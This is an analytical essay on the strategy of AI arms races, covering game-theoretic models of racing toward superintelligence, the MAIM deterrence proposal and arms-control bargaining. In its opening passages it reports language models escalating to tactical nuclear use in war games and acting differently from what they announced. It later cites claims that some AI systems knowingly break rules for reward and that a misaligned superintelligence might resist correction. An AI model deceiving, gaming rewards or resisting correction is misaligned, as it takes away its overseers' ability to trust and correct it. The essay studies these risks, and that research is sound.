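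In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn a model assessed its opponent, announced a planned move and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever gave in or withdrew, even when losing. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, which weakens deterrence between such players. GPT-5.2 was cautious in open-ended games but much more aggressive as a known deadline approached.

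These results show that safety training does not reliably make a model cautious in a war game, but they are weaker evidence of how a real crisis would go. As far as the models knew, no real people would die, and they may have treated the exercise as a game to win or a story to continue. Payne's 21 games involved only three models, and their makers have since replaced all three. Neither experiment had human players for comparison, and people also escalate in war games. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a US-China crisis scenario to language models and to more than 100 national security experts. The two groups broadly agreed but differed on many individual actions.

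No government is known to have given a language model control over nuclear weapons. Models are more likely to influence a crisis by summarising intelligence and drafting options for officials. The June memorandum orders agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff. Payne's result on deadlines is the most relevant to these uses, because officials would rely most on a model's advice when they had the least time to check it.

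## When racing to superintelligence is rational for a state

A state that falls behind in military AI can usually catch up. By contrast, the first state to build superintelligence might gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. But if that state lost control of the system, it would suffer along with everyone else.

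A decisive advantage for the winner raises T, the payoff from advancing alone, and lowers S, the payoff from holding back while the rival advances. Both changes strengthen the case for racing. The risk of losing control of the system lowers the payoff from every outcome in which somebody builds it in a hurry, including T. Which effect is larger depends on estimates that nobody can yet check.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explain why losing control of a superintelligence is a realistic worry. Developers train AI systems by rewarding the behaviour they want, but this does not tell them what goals a system has acquired, and some current systems knowingly break rules to earn the reward. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it has more power and is not switched off, so a superintelligence with the wrong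 goals might resist correction. Rendall and colleagues accept that this outcome is not certain.

Some of the literature is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The strategic arguments are much the same, because many researchers think superintelligence could follow soon after.

### The first models and what came after

Formal models of the problem began with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a given level of capability and chooses how many precautions to take, which slow it down. The fastest team wins. The fewer precautions it took, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster that harms every team.

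Suppose that full precautions reduce a team's capability by one unit, and that two bitterly hostile teams know they are 0.2 units apart. The leader can then take only a fifth of full precautions before the other team would gain by cutting its own and overtaking. In the model, that leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. More teams and greater hostility raise the risk. Letting teams know each other's capabilities can raise it too, because teams that know they are nearly level have the most to gain from cutting precautions.

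In this model a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy, so the model omits the fear most likely to restrain a government. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, weigh the risk of disaster against the harm of losing. Two countries each choose normal or accelerated development, and one of them is certain to build AGI first. If the benefit of being first outweighs the added risk, both accelerate. If the risk outweighs the benefit, both may still accelerate, but mutual restraint is also stable, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise concludes that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation.

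In these models, each side either chooses a policy and keeps to it or follows a fixed set of moves. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, there is a chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Both firms sprint if that chance is low and keep pace with safety research if it is high. In between, either outcome is stable.

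Fudenberg and Koh modelled two competing firms, but they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. If profits grow by 10 per cent a year when both firms sprint and by 5 per cent when both slow to the pace of safety research, slowing down is worth more to both once the yearly chance of disaster exceeds about 5 per cent. One firm may still be tempted to sprint ahead. Hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

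### Four variables and four worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a pause would serve the interests of two states, one of which may be ahead. Each state either races or pauses to make its system as safe as possible. The better choice depends on four variables:

- The capability gap is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard, combining such things as computing power, research progress and national income.
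- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser benefits as much as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI, called D here, is measured against the value of a safe win. D = 3 means a disaster three times as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty is doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. In the formulas, it makes a lead count for less.

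A state that wins by racing causes a disaster 15 per cent of the time, but one that wins after pausing causes none. Take two equal states with a winner's advantage of 1 and low uncertainty (0.1 on the model's scale). If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. If only one races, its chance of winning rises to about 82 per cent. The formulas give these payoffs.

| Outcome for a state | D = 1 | D = 3 |
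|---|---|---|
| It races and its rival pauses (T) | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Both pause (C) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both race (R) | 0.28 | −0.03 |
| It pauses and its rival races (S) | 0.06 | −0.19 |

When D is 1, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma and both race. When D is 3, they are in an assurance game, and each should pause if it thinks the other is at least 48 per cent likely to do the same.

Roussel and colleagues distinguish four "worlds" according to which outcomes are stable. The next table applies their formulas to three sizes of gap, keeping the winner's advantage at 1 and uncertainty at 0.1. Its percentages are the frontrunner's chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

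| World | Stable outcome | Equal states (50%) | Modest lead (73%) | Large lead (88%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | D below 1.6 | D below 2.8 | D below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | D from 1.6 to 8.9 | D from 2.8 to 4.3 | Never |
| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | Never | Never | D from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe harmony | Both pause | D above 8.9 | D above 4.3 | D above 3.6 |

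A higher D moves any pair of states towards harmony, but the effect of the gap between them is less simple. A frontrunner that is far ahead can pause and still probably win. The laggard will probably lose if it is careful, so it has less to lose by racing. Roussel and colleagues describe preemption as dominant near parity, but by their own formulas it covers a wider range of D when one state has a modest lead. A mutual race can persist at much higher values of D between equal states than between unequal ones, up to 8.9, if each state expects the other to race.

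A smaller advantage for the winner also favours a pause. For equal states, cutting that advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the first boundary from 1.6 to 0.8 and the second from 8.9 to 5.9. Keeping the advantage at 1 but doubling uncertainty lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint then adds less to a state's chance of winning.

The 15 per cent figure is weak because it rests on surveys in which AI researchers estimated how likely AI is to turn out disastrously, whereas the figure should measure the extra risk from racing instead of pausing. The same number also determines both how much safety a racing state gives up and how much speed it gains, so changing it alters both the risk and the advantage of racing. At 30 per cent, equal states could sustain a mutual pause once D exceeded 0.6, but neither would pause while its rival raced unless D exceeded 21.

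The pause in this model is also less restrictive than a permanent ban. One of the two states still builds superintelligence safely in the end, so each keeps its chance of winning, which a ban would remove.

### The case that racing dominates

Some analysts think that no level of shared danger would stop the race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the financial economist David Tan (2025) argues that the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision to launch. Let π be the chance that the system is safe, V the value of winning, I the cost of launching, and D the loss that each state suffers in a catastrophe, now in the same units as V. If the winner takes everything, a state that launches first expects a payoff of πV − (1 − π)D − I, and a state that lets its rival launch expects −(1 − π)D. The term (1 − π)D is the same in both payoffs and cancels out, so launching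 first is better whenever πV exceeds I.

Suppose π is 0.5, I is 10 and D is 100. If V exceeds 20, launching is better than letting the rival launch, but its expected value is positive only if V exceeds 120. Tan calls the range between 20 and 120 the "suicide region" because a state there launches even though it expects a loss. If D rises to 1,000, the region stretches from 20 to 1,020.

An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, uses the same term and much the same reasoning, so it is not independent support. It argues that ignoring the risk of extinction is rational for each state, because everyone would share that risk but only the winner would gain supremacy.

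*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a formula for relative power. A state's security equals its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures the strength of the rivalry. By this measure, a state that pauses while its rival advances always becomes less secure. But the formula has no term for catastrophe, so we cannot conclude from it that racing is worth the risk.

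The formula also does not produce a prisoner's dilemma by itself unless ψ is above 1. If racing raises a state's capability from 10 to 12 and ψ is 0.5, each state scores 5 when both pause and 6 when both race, so neither would want an agreement. The paper puts relative power first on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk and misalignment a prospective one. That may well be how governments think, but it does not show that they are right to rank the risks this way.

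Tan's argument is more careful, but it assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will launch even if the state waits. If the rival would instead launch with probability q, waiting has an expected loss of q(1 − π)D, and the catastrophe no longer cancels out of the comparison. If V and D are both 100, launching is better when q is above 20 per cent. If D is 1,000, q must be above 92 per cent. A larger catastrophe therefore does deter a state, unless the state is almost certain that its rival will launch anyway.

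### The case for restraint

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. A rival that saw such a project nearing completion might therefore attack it, or keep up by stealing its results. The advantage would probably be decisive only if capabilities rose very fast, which is also when developers would find it hardest to keep control of the system. Whoever did control it could overpower opponents at home as well as abroad, so an American victory might end the democracy that the project's supporters wanted to defend.

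They conclude that each state would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, which makes the situation an assurance game. With their illustrative payoffs of C = 10, T = 2, R = 1 and S = 0, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11 per cent likely to do the same. This threshold is so low because they set C far above T. Part of that gap is doubtful, since concentrated power harms citizens but may appeal to the leaders who make the decision.

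Katzke and Futerman accept that a state can have good reason to build superintelligence. In their example, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If Chinese domination counts as no better than extinction, building is the smaller risk.

The answer depends on that comparison. Suppose domination is half as bad as extinction and a Chinese system would also have a 10 per cent chance of escaping control. The expected harm from holding back is then 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or 11 per cent of the harm of extinction, almost the same as the 10 per cent from building. If inspections cut the chance of a secret Chinese project from 20 to 5 per cent, restraint would be clearly better on either view.

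Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that winning the race would bring so large an advantage. A state with slightly better AI than its rival might not be able to dominate it, and a much larger lead would be hard to keep. Followers can train their models on the outputs of better ones. Spies could also steal a finished model, because AI companies generally reach only level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 would stop the most capable states. Military strength also depends partly on having large numbers of weapons, which take time to manufacture. If AI systems rapidly improved their successors, one state might still pull far ahead, but it would also be more likely to lose control of them.

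To reflect these doubts, they lower T from 4 to 3, equal to C, and set R at 1 and S at 0. Those numbers do not quite support their conclusion. A state certain that its rival will hold back does equally well by racing or holding back, and a state with any doubt does better by racing. If T were 2.5, a state would do better by holding back when it thought its rival more than 67 per cent likely to do so. They could also have raised S, since losing a less decisive race would do less harm.

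Their better argument is that the two states' choices are connected. A state that starts racing gives its rival a reason to race too. As in the Anglo-German naval race, its real choice is therefore between mutual restraint, worth 3, and mutual racing, worth 1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless.

The two papers make opposite assumptions about whether superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage, but together they narrow the conditions under which racing is rational. A decisive advantage would give the state more to gain, but it would also make an attack or a loss of control more likely. An advocate of racing needs to believe that the advantage would be decisive and that the state could both finish the project and control the result.

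### The beliefs on which they part

Much of the disagreement comes from different answers to a few empirical questions.

| Question | Answer that favours racing | Answer that favours restraint |
|---|---|---|
| How large is the prize? | A short lead brings lasting dominance | Rivals can copy it, steal it or defend themselves |
| How much does haste add to the risk of losing control? | Little, because control is fairly easy or the risk exists anyway | A lot, because safety research needs the time |
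| What will the rival do? | Build superintelligence regardless | Hold back if it expects others to |
| Could a state respond to a breakout, a secret or sudden advance? | No, the lead would become decisive too quickly | Yes, it would see the advance in time |

The choice also depends on how much worse a government considers extinction to be than domination by a rival, so two governments could agree on every answer in the table and still choose differently.

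Evidence on the prize and on control will stay indirect until someone builds a much more capable system. There is more evidence about what rivals are doing. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. A year earlier, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had argued that neither country was in a real race, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced models and developers were releasing many models openly.

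Sceptics of a pause point to Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a path to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment. That is one large Chinese firm's goal and may not be the Chinese government's policy. American officials have been more explicit about racing. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If Chinese leaders take such statements seriously, American policy may make China more likely to race.

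### How far ahead the United States is

The American lead is clearest in compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI. American companies design the most advanced AI chips. Abraham and colleagues note that successive US governments have used export controls to keep critical technology from strategic competitors. Katzke and Futerman think the United States and its allies are uniquely placed to build superintelligence because they control laboratories, data centres and chip factories, though China may be able to compete.

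More computing power does not always produce proportionally better AI. Scharre's 2025 estimate of a 6-to-12-month gap between the leading American and Chinese laboratories suggests that Chinese firms were offsetting much of their shortage of computing power with better methods or by learning from American models. Chips may matter more as AI takes over AI research, because a country with more chips can run more artificial researchers.

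If the American lead is large, the United States has more room to pause than it would in a close race. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a frontrunner with an 88 per cent chance of winning does better by pausing once D exceeds 1.4, even if the laggard races. The laggard would keep racing until D reached 3.6, so China might not pause too. The model has only one round, so it does not count the lead a frontrunner would lose while it paused, which would matter to a government that expects China's chip production to catch up.

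### Governments act on the risk they perceive

The two governments may make these calculations with different estimates. If one of the equal states in the payoff table above believes that D is 1 and the other believes it is 3, the first will race whatever the other does. The second would prefer a mutual pause, but if it knows what the first believes, it will race too, because it expects −0.03 from racing and −0.19 from pausing alone. Greater fear in one government may therefore not be enough to stop a race.

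Roussel and colleagues think the perceived risk is rising. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain later that year. Several governments then set up AI safety institutes. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities, and that the heads of several rival firms supported him.

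This is good evidence of concern among researchers and company leaders, but weaker evidence about the governments that would have to pause. Most of Roussel and colleagues' examples date from 2023 and 2024, before American policy turned towards winning the race. Two of the paper's authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter and has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as they have no experience of it. Leaders who dismissed it would underestimate the danger of losing control, but would also see less reason to attack a rival's project.

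A serious accident that fell short of catastrophe could change their minds. In Roussel and colleagues' model, it could raise D for both states and make a mutual pause stable. Tan, however, expects such a warning to fail because the winner would still take everything. He adds that fear can speed up a race when each side trusts its own safety work more than the other's. If a state thinks its own system is 60 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's 50 per cent, its extra incentive to launch first is 0.1 × D, which grows with the size of the catastrophe. After an accident in one country, the other might conclude that it had to finish first.

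## Deterring a rival's AI project by threatening to disable it

A government that expects its rival to build superintelligence first can threaten to disable the rival's project instead of racing. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed a system of deterrence based on this threat, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, no state would seek sole control of superintelligence because it would expect rivals to disable its project before it succeeded. Rivals could respond with anything from covert sabotage to open attack.

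Rivals would fear both the project's success and a loss of control over it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that states will therefore threaten each other's projects whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy. They recommend warnings, inspections and gradual escalation to make those threats less dangerous. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also considers mutual threats of sabotage a possible default, but stable only if each side can see and disrupt the other's projects.

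### What the threat requires

MAIM can prevent a bid only if rivals can do four things:

- see the project;
- tell when it becomes dangerous;
- stop it, or set it back far enough to matter;
- do so without starting a war that they fear more than the project.

Today's AI projects are vulnerable to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the most advanced models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories also have weak security, and improving it would take time and money away from the race.

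In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives rough probabilities for a case in which the United States leads and China threatens to disable its project. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that its attacks delay American development by at least six months. If the attacks cause that delay, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States backs down instead of risking a world war.

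Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25 per cent. Delaney describes this as the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more, but by his own definitions it is the chance that MAIM does so and the United States also gives in. The chance of such a delay, whether or not the United States gives in, is 42 per cent. The difference, 17 per cent, is the chance that China does serious damage and the United States refuses to back down, which is the outcome most likely to lead to war. These are one researcher's guesses, but they suggest that even a fairly effective threat would be dangerous.

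### MAIM and MAD compared

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat puts at risk | Cities and industry | An AI project, and more if the conflict widens |
| When a state carries it out | After the rival attacks | Before the rival's project succeeds |
| Trigger | A nuclear attack, which is a distinct event despite the risk of false alarms | Some point in gradual and partly hidden research |
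| How long the damage lasts | Decades or longer | Perhaps only months, since developers can rebuild |
| Why it might be a bluff | Retaliation can no longer prevent the attack | The target might retaliate, even with nuclear weapons |

A threat to disable a project early has less of a credibility problem than MAD, because disabling the project in time still prevents the feared harm. Suppose a government puts the harm from a rival's superintelligence at 100 and the expected harm from attacking the project, including the risk of war, at 30. If it is sure that the project will otherwise succeed, attacking reduces its expected harm from 100 to 30, so the rival has good reason to believe the threat.

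The threat is much less believable if carrying it out could lead to nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, note that American policy in 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but that comparison is of little use for predicting how two nuclear powers would act, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

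Wildeford and Delaney also list seven conditions that made MAD work, including a clear trigger, visible attacks and near-certain retaliation. They judge that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these conditions apply to retaliation, whereas MAIM relies on pre-emption. They are right about some of the conditions, since a state that acts first does not need forces that can survive an attack, and the risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody could identify the saboteur. But the saboteur still has to detect the project and succeed in disrupting it. Anonymity also conflicts with their proposal to use early, mild attacks to signal that a rival has crossed a line, because the rival can understand that signal only if it knows who attacked and why.

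In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr objects that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD. The Cold War balance depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, whereas MAIM relies on a constant threat of a first strike. MAIM still somewhat resembles the ABM Treaty, in which each side left its population exposed to reassure the other. Its supporters likewise want states to avoid protecting their AI projects too heavily and to build data centres far from cities. But neither superpower had anything to gain by destroying the other's exposed cities, while a state that fears its rival's AI project has a reason to attack that project.

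### Deciding when to act

A government that plans to act before its rival succeeds must decide when, usually without knowing how close the rival is. Suppose again that the government loses 100 if the rival gains sole control and 30 if it attacks, and that it thinks the rival's project is 50 per cent likely to be a real bid for sole control. It can attack now and lose 30, or wait a month and learn whether the bid is real. If s is the chance that a real bid would succeed within that month, the expected loss from waiting is 0.5 × [100s + 30(1 − s)], or 15 + 35s, because the government will still attack if it finds a real bid in time.

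Waiting is better unless s is above 43 per cent. If the government is 80 per cent sure that the bid is real, it does better to attack if s is above 11 per cent. If it is only 20 per cent sure, it should wait whatever the value of s. The faster a project might succeed, the weaker the evidence a government needs for an attack to be rational.

Hendrycks has suggested drawing a red line at thousands of AI systems carrying out AI research with no human involvement, since each generation could then rapidly build a better one. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replies that this line comes so late that other states might have no time to respond. Developers also automate research gradually, so a state could advance in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. A line based on earlier capabilities would also be hard to apply, because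 new models tend to improve at many things at once and developers often cannot predict by how much.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between fully automated research and superintelligence. They add that deterrence does not need precise lines, noting that the United States has never specified which cyberattacks might bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has shut down its power grid. But rivals may have had other reasons to hold back. A nationwide blackout would also be obvious, whereas no comparable event marks the point at which AI has taken over too much of the research.

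Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that foreign observers can count chips and data centres, but much progress comes from better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that needed far less computing infrastructure than its American competitors. A government that relies on what it can count could miss a real bid for superintelligence. It could also attack a harmless project, for example if it thought a national cloud service's chips were part of such a bid.

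Spying might fill some of the gaps, but the same spies could steal research, so the target could not tell whether its rival was monitoring its progress or trying to get ahead. Each side would also have a reason to spread false information that made its own work look less advanced. If each thought the other was about to attack its project, it might attack first. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

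Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. That is fair if rivals would attack anyway. But if many governments would otherwise hesitate, a doctrine of acting before it is too late makes an attack on doubtful evidence more likely.

### Delay, denial and punishment

Deterrence by denial convinces a state that its project will fail, while deterrence by punishment threatens it with further harm. MAIM relies mainly on denial, but MIRI doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project. The best-known sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises about superintelligence, the United States and China have often sabotaged each other's projects, but Abecassis had not yet seen either side's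 development stop.

Rehman and his colleagues add that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival disable it, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Suppose that success is worth 100 and the attempt costs 10. The attempt is worthwhile unless rivals are more than 90 per cent likely to defeat it. If rivals would also inflict other damage worth 40 whenever they defeated it, a chance of about 64 per cent would be enough to deter the state. Threatening further punishment can therefore deter a state even when sabotage is unreliable, but carrying out that threat would be closer to war than disabling the project alone.

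A delay can still matter if it lasts as long as the leader's advantage. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025, so a six-month delay might have been enough to prevent sole possession. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even a determined state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions. But a state that merely feared sabotage would also spend heavily on protection, so the spending is poor evidence of intentions. Its rival might mistake this for preparation to break out, as in any security dilemma.

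Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum favour deterrence partly because it slows both sides, whereas a race speeds them up. They warn that deterrence would become dangerously unstable if better security made covert sabotage impossible. Rivals would then have only open force, without the mild early steps meant to prevent a war.

Tan argues that greater potential damage discourages a nuclear first strike but not a launch in the race to AGI, where there is no equivalent of a second strike. A reliable ability to disable the rival's project would change this result, because a state that waited could then stop its rival from launching. MAIM's critics doubt that sabotage would be that reliable.

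### Protecting projects instead of exposing them

RAND researchers have mostly taken the opposite approach, seeking stability by making attacks on AI projects less useful. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, Mueller describes three ways to avert such attacks: protect the projects, threaten to punish an attacker, or reassure and reward potential attackers. Protection and threats of retaliation would both undermine MAIM, which requires projects to remain vulnerable.

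James Fearon argues in the same collection, much as Winter-Levy and Lalwani did, that AGI is unlikely to make a disarming nuclear strike possible. If he is right, a state that falls behind in AI would still have its nuclear deterrent and much less reason to attack a rival's AI project. Mueller cautions, like Geist and Lohn, that fear of such a strike alone could still lead a state to attack.

The contributors also disagree about whether slowing AI would help. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives. MAIM could lengthen that period, and she thinks a faster, more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety and security. He thinks a delay is valuable if developers use it to make their systems safer.

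In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or slow it. Mazarr proposes something similar, along with public promises not to attack a rival's AI projects. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many uneven steps, so that no single moment gives one country complete superiority.

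If Mazarr is right about the pace of progress, there may never be a project worth starting a war over. If progress instead comes in a sudden jump, hidden and protected projects would be harder for a rival to notice or stop. Mazarr also wants the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese projects while concealing and dispersing parts of its own AI infrastructure. These proposals would conflict if China did the same, because each country would know less about the other.

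A state might reduce its rivals' motive to attack by reassuring them, without hiding anything. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their existence even if it had AI capable of overpowering them. Rivals would only need to trust it enough to see war as the worse choice. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that American promises would reassure Russia. Delaney sees the same difficulty, since nobody could enforce such a promise once the United States had an overwhelming advantage. One possible remedy he mentions is for American developers to design their AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to build a system without that limit.

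### A substitute for a treaty or the enforcement behind one

Hendrycks and Khoja say that the simplest forms of MAIM need no treaty, but that the more stable forms include verification and enforcement. They expect the threat of sabotage to push wary rivals towards inspections that they would otherwise have little reason to accept. MIRI finds this circular, because states are supposed to use the threat to obtain inspections, but without inspections they do not know when to carry it out.

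Inspections could make alarms about a rival's AI project much more reliable, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that 5 per cent of large AI projects are real bids for sole control. If spies identify 80 per cent of the real bids but also raise a false alarm about 20 per cent of the other projects, only about 17 per cent of alarms are genuine. Under the earlier assumptions, attacking is worthwhile only if the chance that the alarm is genuine exceeds 30 per cent, so a state should ignore an alarm unless it has other evidence. If inspectors identify 90 per cent of real bids and raise false alarms about only 2 per cent of other projects, about 70 per cent of alarms are genuine. The threat to disable a project is then more believable, and a state that keeps to the agreement has less reason to fear it.

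An agreement could also define the line that states must not cross. MIRI recommends drawing it much earlier than automated research, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, even though this would delay some of AI's benefits. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, proposed in 2023 that countries agree to a moratorium and be willing to destroy a data centre that violated it. Under his proposal, states would use force to uphold a rule that the parties have already accepted, whereas in the simplest form of MAIM each state decides for itself when a rival has gone too far.

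The threat therefore seems more useful for enforcing a treaty than for replacing one. Enforcement against a nuclear power would still be dangerous, so the parties would need milder responses to small violations, and some might refuse to use force at all. Threats alone also can't satisfy a state that is far behind. Hendrycks and Khoja think Russia, which has a weak AI programme, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. A treaty could at least offer such a state a share of the benefits in exchange for restraint.

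## How an arms agreement changes the conditions

Sabotage or force might help to uphold an agreement, but rivals would first have to reach one and have reasons to keep it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon raised a puzzle that also applies to arming. War is costly and risky, so rational states should be able to find a settlement they all prefer to fighting. An explanation of a war therefore has to show why the two sides did not settle.

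Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states seldom agree to limit their arms when doing so could save them money. Two rivals that each spend 100 on arms and end up equally strong could instead agree to spend 20 each, stay equally strong and keep the other 80. Yet states spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016. Vaynman (2026), in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, fewer than one a year.

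### Playing the game repeatedly

Rivals usually face the same prisoner's dilemma year after year, so a state that breaks an agreement can expect its rival to stop complying too.

Suppose two states play the game every year with T = 4, C = 3 and R = 2. Each holds back until it catches the other arming, and then arms for good. Let the discount factor δ be the value of next year's payoff as a share of this year's. A state that keeps the agreement gets 3 every year, while one that cheats gets 4 in the first year and 2 in every later year. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R), which is 0.5 here.

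If the rival takes k years to discover the cheating and respond, the cheat gets a payoff of 4 in each of those years, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.5. For a delay of four years, δ must be at least 0.84. A government with a discount factor of 0.8 would keep an agreement if its rival would detect cheating and respond within three years, but with the same payoffs it would break the agreement if the rival took four.

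Inspectors may also catch cheating only some of the time. With δ at 0.9, losing 1 in every later year is equivalent to losing 9 today. If inspectors have a chance d of catching a cheat in any year, one more year of cheating gains 1 and brings an expected loss of 9d, so a chance of about 11 per cent is enough to deter it. If a military lead were valuable enough to make T 10, the chance would have to be 78 per cent. If T were above 12, even certain detection would not deter cheating, because the first year's gain would exceed the discounted value of all the later losses.

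Before rivals can enforce an agreement, they have to settle its terms. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) shows that caring about the future makes enforcement easier but can make bargaining harder. For example, racing might be worth 2 a year to each of two states, A and B, while one possible treaty is worth 2.6 to A and 3.4 to B, and another is worth 3.4 to A and 2.6 to B. If A rejects the first treaty for a year, it loses 0.6, but if B then accepts the second, A gains an extra 0.8 in every later year. With δ at 0.75, holding out pays if B is more than 25 per cent likely to give in. With δ at 0.95, a 4 per cent chance is enough. B can reason in the same way, so two patient states may keep racing while each waits for the other to concede.

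### Transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman think arms control is rare partly because inspectors who check compliance also see things that would help their own government in a war. They call this the transparency-security trade-off. The usual explanation, that states fear secret cheating, is incomplete in their view because a state can prove that it is complying by letting its rival look. If inspectors could go anywhere at any time, neither side would need to trust the other.

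In their model, state B can try to arm in secret, and state A can respond by arming, imposing sanctions or attacking. Without an agreement, B arms. A knows this, but B still keeps A's inspectors out because openness would help A in a conflict. Both could do better if A made concessions in return for B's restraint, but the agreement would have to meet two requirements.

The transparency requirement is that A must be likely enough to catch B cheating. Suppose a month of secret work costs B 1 and has a 10 per cent chance of producing a new weapon. Having the weapon would leave B 60 better off than being caught and punished. B's expected gain from a month's cheating is 0.1 × 60 − 1, or 5. Suppose the most A can offer for compliance is worth 20 to B. B loses this reward if the weapon appears, which A cannot miss, or if the work fails that month but A detects it. With a monthly chance of detection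 d, B's expected loss is 20 × (0.1 + 0.9d), or 2 + 18d. B complies if this loss is at least 5, so d must be at least 17 per cent. If the work had a 20 per cent chance of success each month, d would have to be at least 44 per cent.

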